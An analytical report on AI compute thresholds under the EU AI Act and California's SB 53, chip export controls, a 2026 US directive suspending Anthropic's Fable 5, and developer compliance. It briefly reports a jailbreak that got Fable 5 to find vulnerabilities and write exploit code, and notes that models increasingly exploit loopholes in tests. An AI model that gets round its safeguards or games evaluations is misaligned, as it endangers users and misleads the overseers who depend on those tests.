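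FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research-information institute, rejected the use of a compute threshold when the Commission consulted on its guidelines in 2025. In its *GPAI Consultation* reply, the institute called compute imprecise and hard to determine, and said that a threshold gives developers a reason to avoid regulation while still building risky models. It preferred criteria based on how people might use a model, but general-purpose models have too many uses to list, which is why the Commission turned to compute. The objection about avoidance is stronger, though its strength depends on how compute is counted.

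Heim is also an author of the EU study, so its support for compute thresholds is not an independent second opinion.

### What goes into the total

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model and use reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training compute. They argued that the scaling laws are based on pre-training and that later training uses far less compute, usually about 1 percent of the pre-training amount and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. They also thought it impractical to measure compute again after every round of fine-tuning.

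Their second argument was soon outdated. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 in the later stages of training. They say they probably wouldn't have predicted such a shift a year earlier. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, so if V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is the other 80 percent, R1's total is about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU threshold.

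The EU and California laws both count the later stages. The AI Act's recital 111, a passage that explains the law's intent, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the count. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and its guidelines apply that rule to particular cases.

| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
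|---|---|
| Any training that directly changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models whose parameters go into a merged model | Yes |
| Training a larger "teacher" model that the new model learns from | No |
| Training a separate model that scores the new model's answers | No |
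| Failed experiments whose results the developer discards | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

**Reinforcement learning** can use far more compute to produce attempts than to learn from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play because the moves were useful mainly to that program at that stage of its training. It would probably also be counted under the Commission's general rule, although the Commission's guidelines don't discuss this case.

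**Synthetic data** is text or other material that an AI model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission expects it to count the compute for all 100. This is stricter than the approach of Erben and colleagues, who would generally leave out the compute for reusable synthetic data, as they would for any other dataset, though they noted that recital 111 lists synthetic data. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other material online. Under that wording, a developer could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, but its rivals could then use the data too.

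Discarded runs don't count if the company keeps only what its staff learned from them. A company could use 10^25 FLOP on experiments, find a better training method, and count only the final run that used it. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe one model, but the total can greatly understate the compute used to develop it.

Merged models raise the question of double counting. If a developer combines the parameters of ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture of experts, the total could be counted as 10^26 FLOP (the sum) or 10^25 FLOP (the compute of the largest model). Erben and colleagues favour counting only the largest model, because combining models doesn't add their abilities together, but they admit that developers could use this rule to hide compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total would probably be the sum, since they include the compute used to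 train the parameters that a developer combines.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is the most obvious gap. Suppose a teacher is trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and its student uses 5 × 10^24, including the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data. The student is below the EU threshold, however much ability it learned from the teacher. It is hard to avoid leaving out the teacher's training compute, because nobody knows how to work out what share of that training a student has inherited. Counting all of it would also put many small and fairly weak models above the threshold.

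California's definition is much shorter. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that it includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. SB 53 names reinforcement learning, which recital 111 of the AI Act doesn't, but it leaves open how to treat synthetic data, merged models and distillation. A developer close to 10^26 operations would have to settle those questions with its lawyers. SB 53 also counts integer operations, whereas the AI Act counts only floating-point ones. That would matter if developers moved much of their training to integer arithmetic.

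### Small models and modified models

The EU's lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps developers decide whether their model counts as general-purpose. The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover. The higher figure was still current at the end of July 2026, when Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarised the rules.

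The guidelines' examples show why the Commission preferred compute to a parameter count. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and falls below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The guidelines also give examples of models too narrow to count as general-purpose, including one trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech.

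For companies that modify someone else's model, the one-third rule sets a threshold relative to the original model's training compute, because the same extra data takes more compute to process in a larger model. A company that retrained Llama 3.1 405B would become the developer of a new model at about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with about 1.1 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3. If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If Meta had kept Llama's details secret, companies that modified it could have become developers after about a quarter as much extra training.

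The rule has a gap for models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with 2 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the added compute is only 22 percent of the original, so by this test the company hasn't become the developer of a new model. The original developer did none of the extra training. On a plain reading of the guidelines, neither company has to notify the Commission.

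This gap does not arise when the original developer does the extra training itself, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model. Each update adds to the model's compute total, so a developer can become subject to systemic-risk duties for a model long after releasing it.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, instead had a fixed threshold for modified models. According to a California Assembly analysis, it covered models made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. SB 53 has no separate threshold for modified models. It applies to companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It adds the compute used for later modifications to the model's original total.

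### How a model can leave or enter the EU's top class

If a developer trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and argues that it is not among the most advanced, the developer has to supply the evidence. The Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's size, architecture and training data. It also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold, so the case is easier to make for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 10^26.

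"Most advanced" refers to the leading models at the time of notification, so a model that would have belonged to the class in 2024 may not belong to it now. This gives the Commission some flexibility even though the threshold is fixed. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 would cover older types of model that probably don't pose systemic risks. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to a change. Unless the threshold changes, developers of unremarkable models have to argue case by case that their models don't belong to the class.

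A developer may also argue, for some other reason, that its model poses no systemic risk despite being highly capable. It can't rely on its safeguards to make that case. The Commission thinks that even when a dangerous model has good safeguards, someone needs to keep checking them.

Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must show the developer a draft of the decision and let it respond. After an acceptance, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that its information was seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

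The Commission can also impose the extra duties on models below 10^25 FLOP by designating them. This is the EU's main way to cover models that are more capable than expected from their training compute, such as distilled models. The Commission applies criteria in an annex to the Act, which include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The duties begin when the Commission tells the developer of its decision. After six months the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, and it can ask again six months after a refusal.

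The Commission can also designate a model whose developer failed to give notice that it had passed the threshold. The duties then apply from the moment the model qualified, and the developer may be fined. SB 53 has neither procedure, so a model is a frontier model in California if and only if its total training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold only once it knows enough to judge the model's capabilities or impact, which may not be until after release. Designation therefore lacks one advantage of a compute threshold, which can apply before a model is released.

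### Can regulators check the figure?

Developers report their own compute figures. A notification in the EU must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and found that none had an independent technical way to verify reported totals or to confirm that developers had disclosed all the relevant training runs. Heim and Koessler listed external verification among the advantages of compute, but they were describing how cloud companies could use their own records. Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators obtain those records.

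The AI Office can ask for the details behind an estimate and check whether they are consistent. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that kept 16,384 H100 chips busy for 67 days. At full speed, the chips could have performed about 9.5 × 10^25 operations in that time, so the report implies utilisation of under 10 percent, far below the normal range. But if the true figure was 1.2 × 10^25 and the developer reported 9 × 10^24, the difference would fall within the ordinary variation in utilisation. This check can expose a large understatement, but it is weakest close to the threshold, where a small understatement would be enough to bring a model below it.

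Another possible sign of under-reporting is a model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating such models. However, a more efficient training method would produce the same pattern.

Undeclared training runs are a separate problem. Governments could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must, or could keep a register of large data centres. A register would show who can train a large model, but not who has done so. xAI's data centre in Memphis had 100,000 H100 chips by July 2024. At 40 percent utilisation, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about a month, so a run of either size could start and finish between quarterly inspections. Employees would know about the run, which is why Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers alongside the technical checks.

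## Does compute still give regulators a hold on the most capable models?

Governments rely on compute in two ways. The AI Act and the American state laws use training compute to decide which models to cover, on the assumption that it identifies the ones that matter. The US government restricts exports of AI chips, assuming that developers can't build the most capable models without enough compute. Either assumption could fail without the other. If good models needed little compute to train, a compute threshold would miss them, but a country short of chips might still struggle to run enough experiments or serve enough users to keep up.

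The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered most of the leading models of 2025, along with several far less capable ones. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP probably missed most of the leading models. Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones but seem to be only months behind in capability, and nobody knows how far behind they would be without the chip controls.

### Which models are above the thresholds?

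Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much compute goes into AI models, has the best public count of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 that were publicly disclosed.

Most of those figures are estimates, because few developers publish their compute. Epoch AI labels nine of them high-precision and ten speculative. It says speculative figures in its wider database can be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. For models such as GPT-4o, the institute estimated compute from benchmark scores. It fitted a curve to models with known compute, then used the curve to convert a given score into a compute estimate. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24,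 below it. Another 22 models were probably under the threshold, but their estimates were too uncertain to rule them out.

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | Yes | Uncertain |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Uncertain |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably not |
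| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Barely | No |
| Metabrain (Aramco) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Barely | No |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | No figure | Probably not | No |

Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, was trained with slightly more than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP but was never a leading model. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini probably fall below the threshold because they are small, even though they were much better at mathematics and coding than the original GPT-4.

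Training compute is easier to estimate for Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because their developers often publish the parameter and token counts used to calculate it. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Z.ai's GLM-5, from February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting only pre-training, both are below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A later version of GLM-5, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model on an index of cyber capabilities in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Further training may have taken it above the threshold by then.

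The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP did worse. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that most state-of-the-art models over the next two and a half years used less than three times as much. That puts them under about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold but below the American one.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5 exceeds California's frontier-model threshold of 10^26 FLOP because they don't know how much compute either model used. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-5 used less, both are below the threshold. But Epoch AI also guesses that GPT-4.5 used only slightly less compute than xAI's Grok 4, which used about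 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In that case, GPT-5 could be above or below the threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 were 10 and 80. "Notable" means state of the art, highly cited or otherwise important, so the count of all models would be higher.

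The forecast is hard to evaluate. It assumed that the compute used in the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year, from 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3 in February 2025 to about 4.5 × 10^27 by August 2026. But in the second half of 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, which used about a ninth of that. Growth may have stalled, or developers may have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to see it.

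A stall is plausible because a very large run uses chips that a company wants for other things. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A 10^27 FLOP run would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, which would have tied up about half the company's stock for three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also has to serve its users and run experiments.

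### Why is training compute a weaker guide than it was?

**Better algorithms** let developers reach the same performance with less training compute, through cleaner data and better architectures and training methods. In a 2024 study of language models released since 2012, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. If that pace has continued, a developer in December 2026 could match the original GPT-4 with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Even at the slowest rate in that range, it would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold.

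Better algorithms don't stop a compute threshold from identifying the leading developers, because those developers use them too. But the compute needed to produce any fixed ability, such as competent help with making a pathogen, keeps shrinking and eventually falls below any fixed threshold.

**Reinforcement learning** changed the trade-off more abruptly. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on all later training. They then introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many intermediate steps. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold, though the figure rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. In its example, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while later training still costs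 $2 million. A tenfold saving is as large as the gap between the EU and American thresholds.

Part of that saving may be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this later stage tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 percent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months. Scaling this stage further would then raise total training compute substantially, and both the EU and California count reinforcement learning toward that total. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Bengio and colleagues also report that larger initial training runs still improve models, even as more of the progress comes from later techniques.

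**Inference compute** is harder to account for in a threshold. A trained model can do better on a hard problem by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. If one user asks a model once to find a flaw in a program, and another runs it a thousand times and checks every answer, the second has a more dangerous tool even though the training compute is the same. The developer may not know how much inference compute a user will use, particularly if the model is open-weight.

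Extra inference is also getting cheaper. The cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's index of the industry's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

**Distillation** has no comparable measured rate, but one case gives a sense of its scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for training. Even at 2,000 tokens per exchange, that would be about 3 × 10^10 tokens, or 0.2 percent of the amount DeepSeek-V3 trained on. Training on that much text adds very little to a model's total compute, however much it improves the model's abilities.

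Distillation and better algorithms both help frontier abilities reach small models, and the data can't separate their effects. The closest thing to a combined measure is how quickly this happens. Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to be available in less than a year in open models that run on a personal computer.

### The critics and the replies

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast. Part of her evidence was that recent small models outperformed older ones many times their size. She also argued that nobody could reliably predict which abilities would appear at which scale, and concluded that thresholds as governments were using them would probably fail to reduce risk.

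GPT-5 supports her case better than anything available when she wrote it, because a leading developer improved its flagship model while using less training compute than it had months earlier. The earlier evidence, that small models beat older, larger ones, showed only that thresholds become outdated. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a shift from training to inference would further weaken any rule based on training compute.

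Defenders of thresholds answer that governments can update them, but the direction of the update depends on the aim. A threshold meant to cover the leading models has to rise as developers use more compute, while one meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall, because models need less and less compute to reach that level. A falling threshold soon covers too many models to manage. By Epoch AI's count, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025.

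The AI Act aims at the most advanced models, so the EU debate has been about raising the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude Mistral's two large models on Epoch AI's list, but also 21 of the other 23 models with a numerical estimate, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. That may have become less of a problem as newer models used more compute, but it is a reason to check which models would drop out before choosing a round number.

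The European Commission has also been slow to update the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to a change.

Even if a dangerous ability later spreads to small models, it will probably appear first in models trained with the most compute, which gives regulators time to study it. The cyber data fit this pattern, since in October 2026 the best open-weight model scored where the best closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier.

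A compute threshold has to cover large models in general, because the most capable model at a given moment often isn't the one trained with the most compute. A threshold set just below the largest known training run would often miss it, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is less likely to. Early warning of a model's capabilities also helps only if somebody acts on it, because safeguards on a closed model won't restrain people using an open model that catches up seven months later.

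The remaining defence of the threshold is that false positives do little harm, because the developer of a harmless model can ask the Commission to take it out of the class. That is a fair answer to complaints about Metabrain, but it doesn't address small models that the threshold misses, such as o4-mini. If false positives did so little harm, the obvious way to catch such models would be to lower the threshold a lot, but the governments of France and Germany were asking for a higher one.

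### What could replace a compute threshold?

Testing a model's capabilities measures what regulators care about, but the result depends on the tester's budget for inference compute. A model that fails to find a software flaw in ten attempts might find it in ten thousand. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at exploiting loopholes in tests. Someone also still has to decide which of the thousands of existing models deserve an expensive evaluation, and compute was meant to be the basis for that decision.

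American federal policy moved some way towards using capability as a trigger for oversight in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the White House then briefly explored government review of the most capable systems before release. The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme.

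In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of individual models, with a company's spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. A spending threshold would count experiments and would cover a company's small models as well as its large ones. At OpenAI, most compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or to serving users. Its projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while its flagship's training compute fell.

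A rule based on spending would also have to set the point in a company's growth at which it applies. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have excluded the company in 2023 and would include it now, which seems right. The threshold would work less well for a low-spending developer that distils a larger company's model, or for one that can hide its spending inside a parent company. Revenue, which the American states use, is a poorer measure than spending, since a laboratory with billions from investors may have nothing to sell yet.

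Existing laws combine criteria in different ways. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with both a frontier model and high revenue, which narrows the group. The EU's top class includes models that qualify by either compute or designation, which widens it. Only an either-or test like the EU's can reach a small but dangerous model. That test needs workable criteria for designation, but work on the criteria for systemic risk was a low priority in the internal note described by LexisNexis.

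The most promising combination would use companies' research spending to decide which of them must test their models, and the test results to decide which safeguards each model needs. A regulator could still add exceptions. Compute would remain useful as an early sign that a large model is coming.

### Can chip controls limit what developers build?

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips. The H800 stayed within the limits until the government tightened them a year later. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have capped chip exports to most countries and required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration blocked the H20,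 a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, in April, withdrew the framework in May, and agreed that summer to let H20 sales resume. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds.

Smugglers have also got chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they took in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If these were all H100s running at 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 would pass 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and one of 140,000 would pass 10^26 in 21 days. The chips are of several types and belong to many buyers, so no single company could use them all this way. But even the low estimate is enough chips to train a model that the EU would presume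 to carry systemic risk.

China can also train large models without smuggling chips. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. Export controls therefore can't stop a country as large as China from training models above the EU threshold.

Export controls on advanced chips may still limit how much Chinese companies can do above 10^25 FLOP. Only four of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list of those trained above that level came from Chinese developers. The largest of the four, GLM-4-Plus, used an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a thirteenth of Grok-3's total. At the end of 2025, five American companies held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

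The gap in capability looks smaller than the gap in compute. Frontier training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, so a thirteenfold shortage corresponds to a lag of about 19 months. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, was 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities. The comparison is rough, because the compute figures are from mid-2025 and the capability figure is from October 2026 and covers a single field. The capability figure also compares open models with closed ones, so a closed Chinese model might be closer to the lead. Still, the comparison suggests that Chinese developers have made up for part of their compute shortage through efficient methods, distillation or both.

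It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to the export controls, because they began the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, leaving almost no earlier period for comparison. Chinese companies stockpiled chips before each tightening and rented others in data centres abroad. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which had been legal to export until October 2023, so its success is poor evidence that the later rules failed. The controls may also have pushed Chinese developers towards efficient training and domestic chips sooner. American companies had more money and an earlier start, either of which would have produced some gap without any controls.

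Comparing flagship models probably understates the effect of the controls. Training one good model takes a small share of a leading company's chips, and most of the rest go to experiments and to serving users. A company short of chips can still concentrate them on one impressive model while testing fewer ideas or serving fewer customers than its competitors. An assessment of whether the controls work should therefore consider experiments and customer capacity as well as benchmark scores.

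### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls directly to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

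Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a business could breach such controls by letting a foreign employee use an internal tool that sends requests to the model.

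The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and said a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

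Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that all eight other models it named, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, cutting off foreigners' access to Fable 5 didn't deprive them of the ability that prompted the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. But the dispute illustrates a problem for any law triggered by capability, because the government and the developer had the same report and disagreed about whether it showed anything dangerous.

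The controls lasted less than three weeks. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

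OpenAI came under the same kind of pressure as Anthropic when the government asked it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reported.

There is little evidence about harm either way. Polls in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. That is mildly reassuring about Fable 5's return, but a public poll could easily miss a few serious attacks on companies, and it can't show what would have happened if the model had stayed online throughout June.

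The directive was far quicker than restricting chips. It took effect within hours and applied to an existing model, whatever its training compute. It worked because Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. If Anthropic had published the parameters on June 9, people around the world could have downloaded copies before the order arrived, and no directive to the company would have recovered them.

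## Do developers comply with the rules?

The largest American developers have all published safety frameworks. Each has also published at least some of the training-data summaries that the EU requires, though many came late and dozens still seem to be missing. It is much harder to establish whether developers follow their frameworks. The best-documented accusation that a developer failed to follow its framework is ten months old, and no regulator or court has publicly ruled on it.

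### Who has published what?

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by late 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six more that signed the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later, but hadn't published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

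The gaps were much the same six months later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to June 3, lists no published framework for Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai (Zhipu's new name) and urges Mistral to publish one. None of the four companies is clearly breaking the law. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and DeepSeek-V3 and Z.ai's GLM-5 used less than a tenth of that in pre-training. Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to submit a framework to the AI Office, so it may have an unpublished one.

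SB 53 most likely covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and all five have published frameworks (Anthropic wrote a separate document for SB 53). The overall compliance rate is unclear because nobody seems to have compiled a list of the companies above the law's threshold.

SB 53 also requires a public report with each new frontier model. Most large developers already publish something similar, called a system card or model card, but nobody seems to have systematically checked these reports against the statute. The clearest omission came before the law took effect, when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues note.

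Compliance with the EU's training-data summary requirement is easier to check, because developers must publish a summary for every new general-purpose model. The AI Office's six-page template has sections for general information about the model, a list of data sources, and an account of how the developer dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The sources include public datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data.

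Compliance was very poor at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every training content summary published by January 12, 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began. They found five, none from a major developer. OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none in March, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. Some companies had instead put a paragraph or two about training data into other documents. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which lists broad categories such as data from the company's business operations and AI-generated data.

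AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker based on the same researchers' method, counted 80 summaries as of December 2. The lab also has a preliminary list of 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it couldn't find one. Google developed 14 of them, Anthropic six, and Black Forest Labs, IBM and OpenAI four each.

Dividing 80 by 126 would give an incorrect compliance rate of 63 percent, because some summaries cover a whole family of models and others are for old models, such as Microsoft's Phi-2, that didn't need one until August 2027. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for the related models Sol and Terra, and the company may think one document is enough for all three.

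The gaps also differ between companies. The six Anthropic models without a summary are all Claude models numbered 4.6 or lower, and every higher-numbered Claude on the tracker has one. It looks as though Anthropic started publishing summaries in 2026 but didn't add them for the models it had already released since the duty began. A late start explains Google's gaps less well, since Gemini 3 Pro has a summary and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash doesn't.

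The lab grades each summary from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness to people such as copyright holders, using a method with 242 checks. The best grades went mostly to small developers of open models, including Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI got a grade above C+. DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both, and Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F.

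A low grade for a published summary is weaker evidence of a breach than a missing summary. The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, but Blankvoort and colleagues point out that the AI Office has not explained how to judge whether one is detailed enough. They call low-quality summaries only "potentially in breach".

### How good are the documents and practices?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the main scoring study besides the work of the Future of Life Institute and of Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI. All three give developers low marks, but they measure different things.

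| | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they measure | The text of safety frameworks | Safety practices in general | Public disclosure about models and their use |
| Who judges | SaferAI's researchers | Seven outside experts | Mainly university researchers |
| Companies | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| Criteria | 65 | 37 | 100 |
| Lowest and highest | 8% (Cohere), 34% (Anthropic) | F (Mistral), C+ (Anthropic) | 14 (xAI and Midjourney), 95 (IBM) |
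| Middle of the range | Median 18% | Not given | Average 41 out of 100 |

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving a firm commitment ("we will") a higher score than a loose one ("we may consider").

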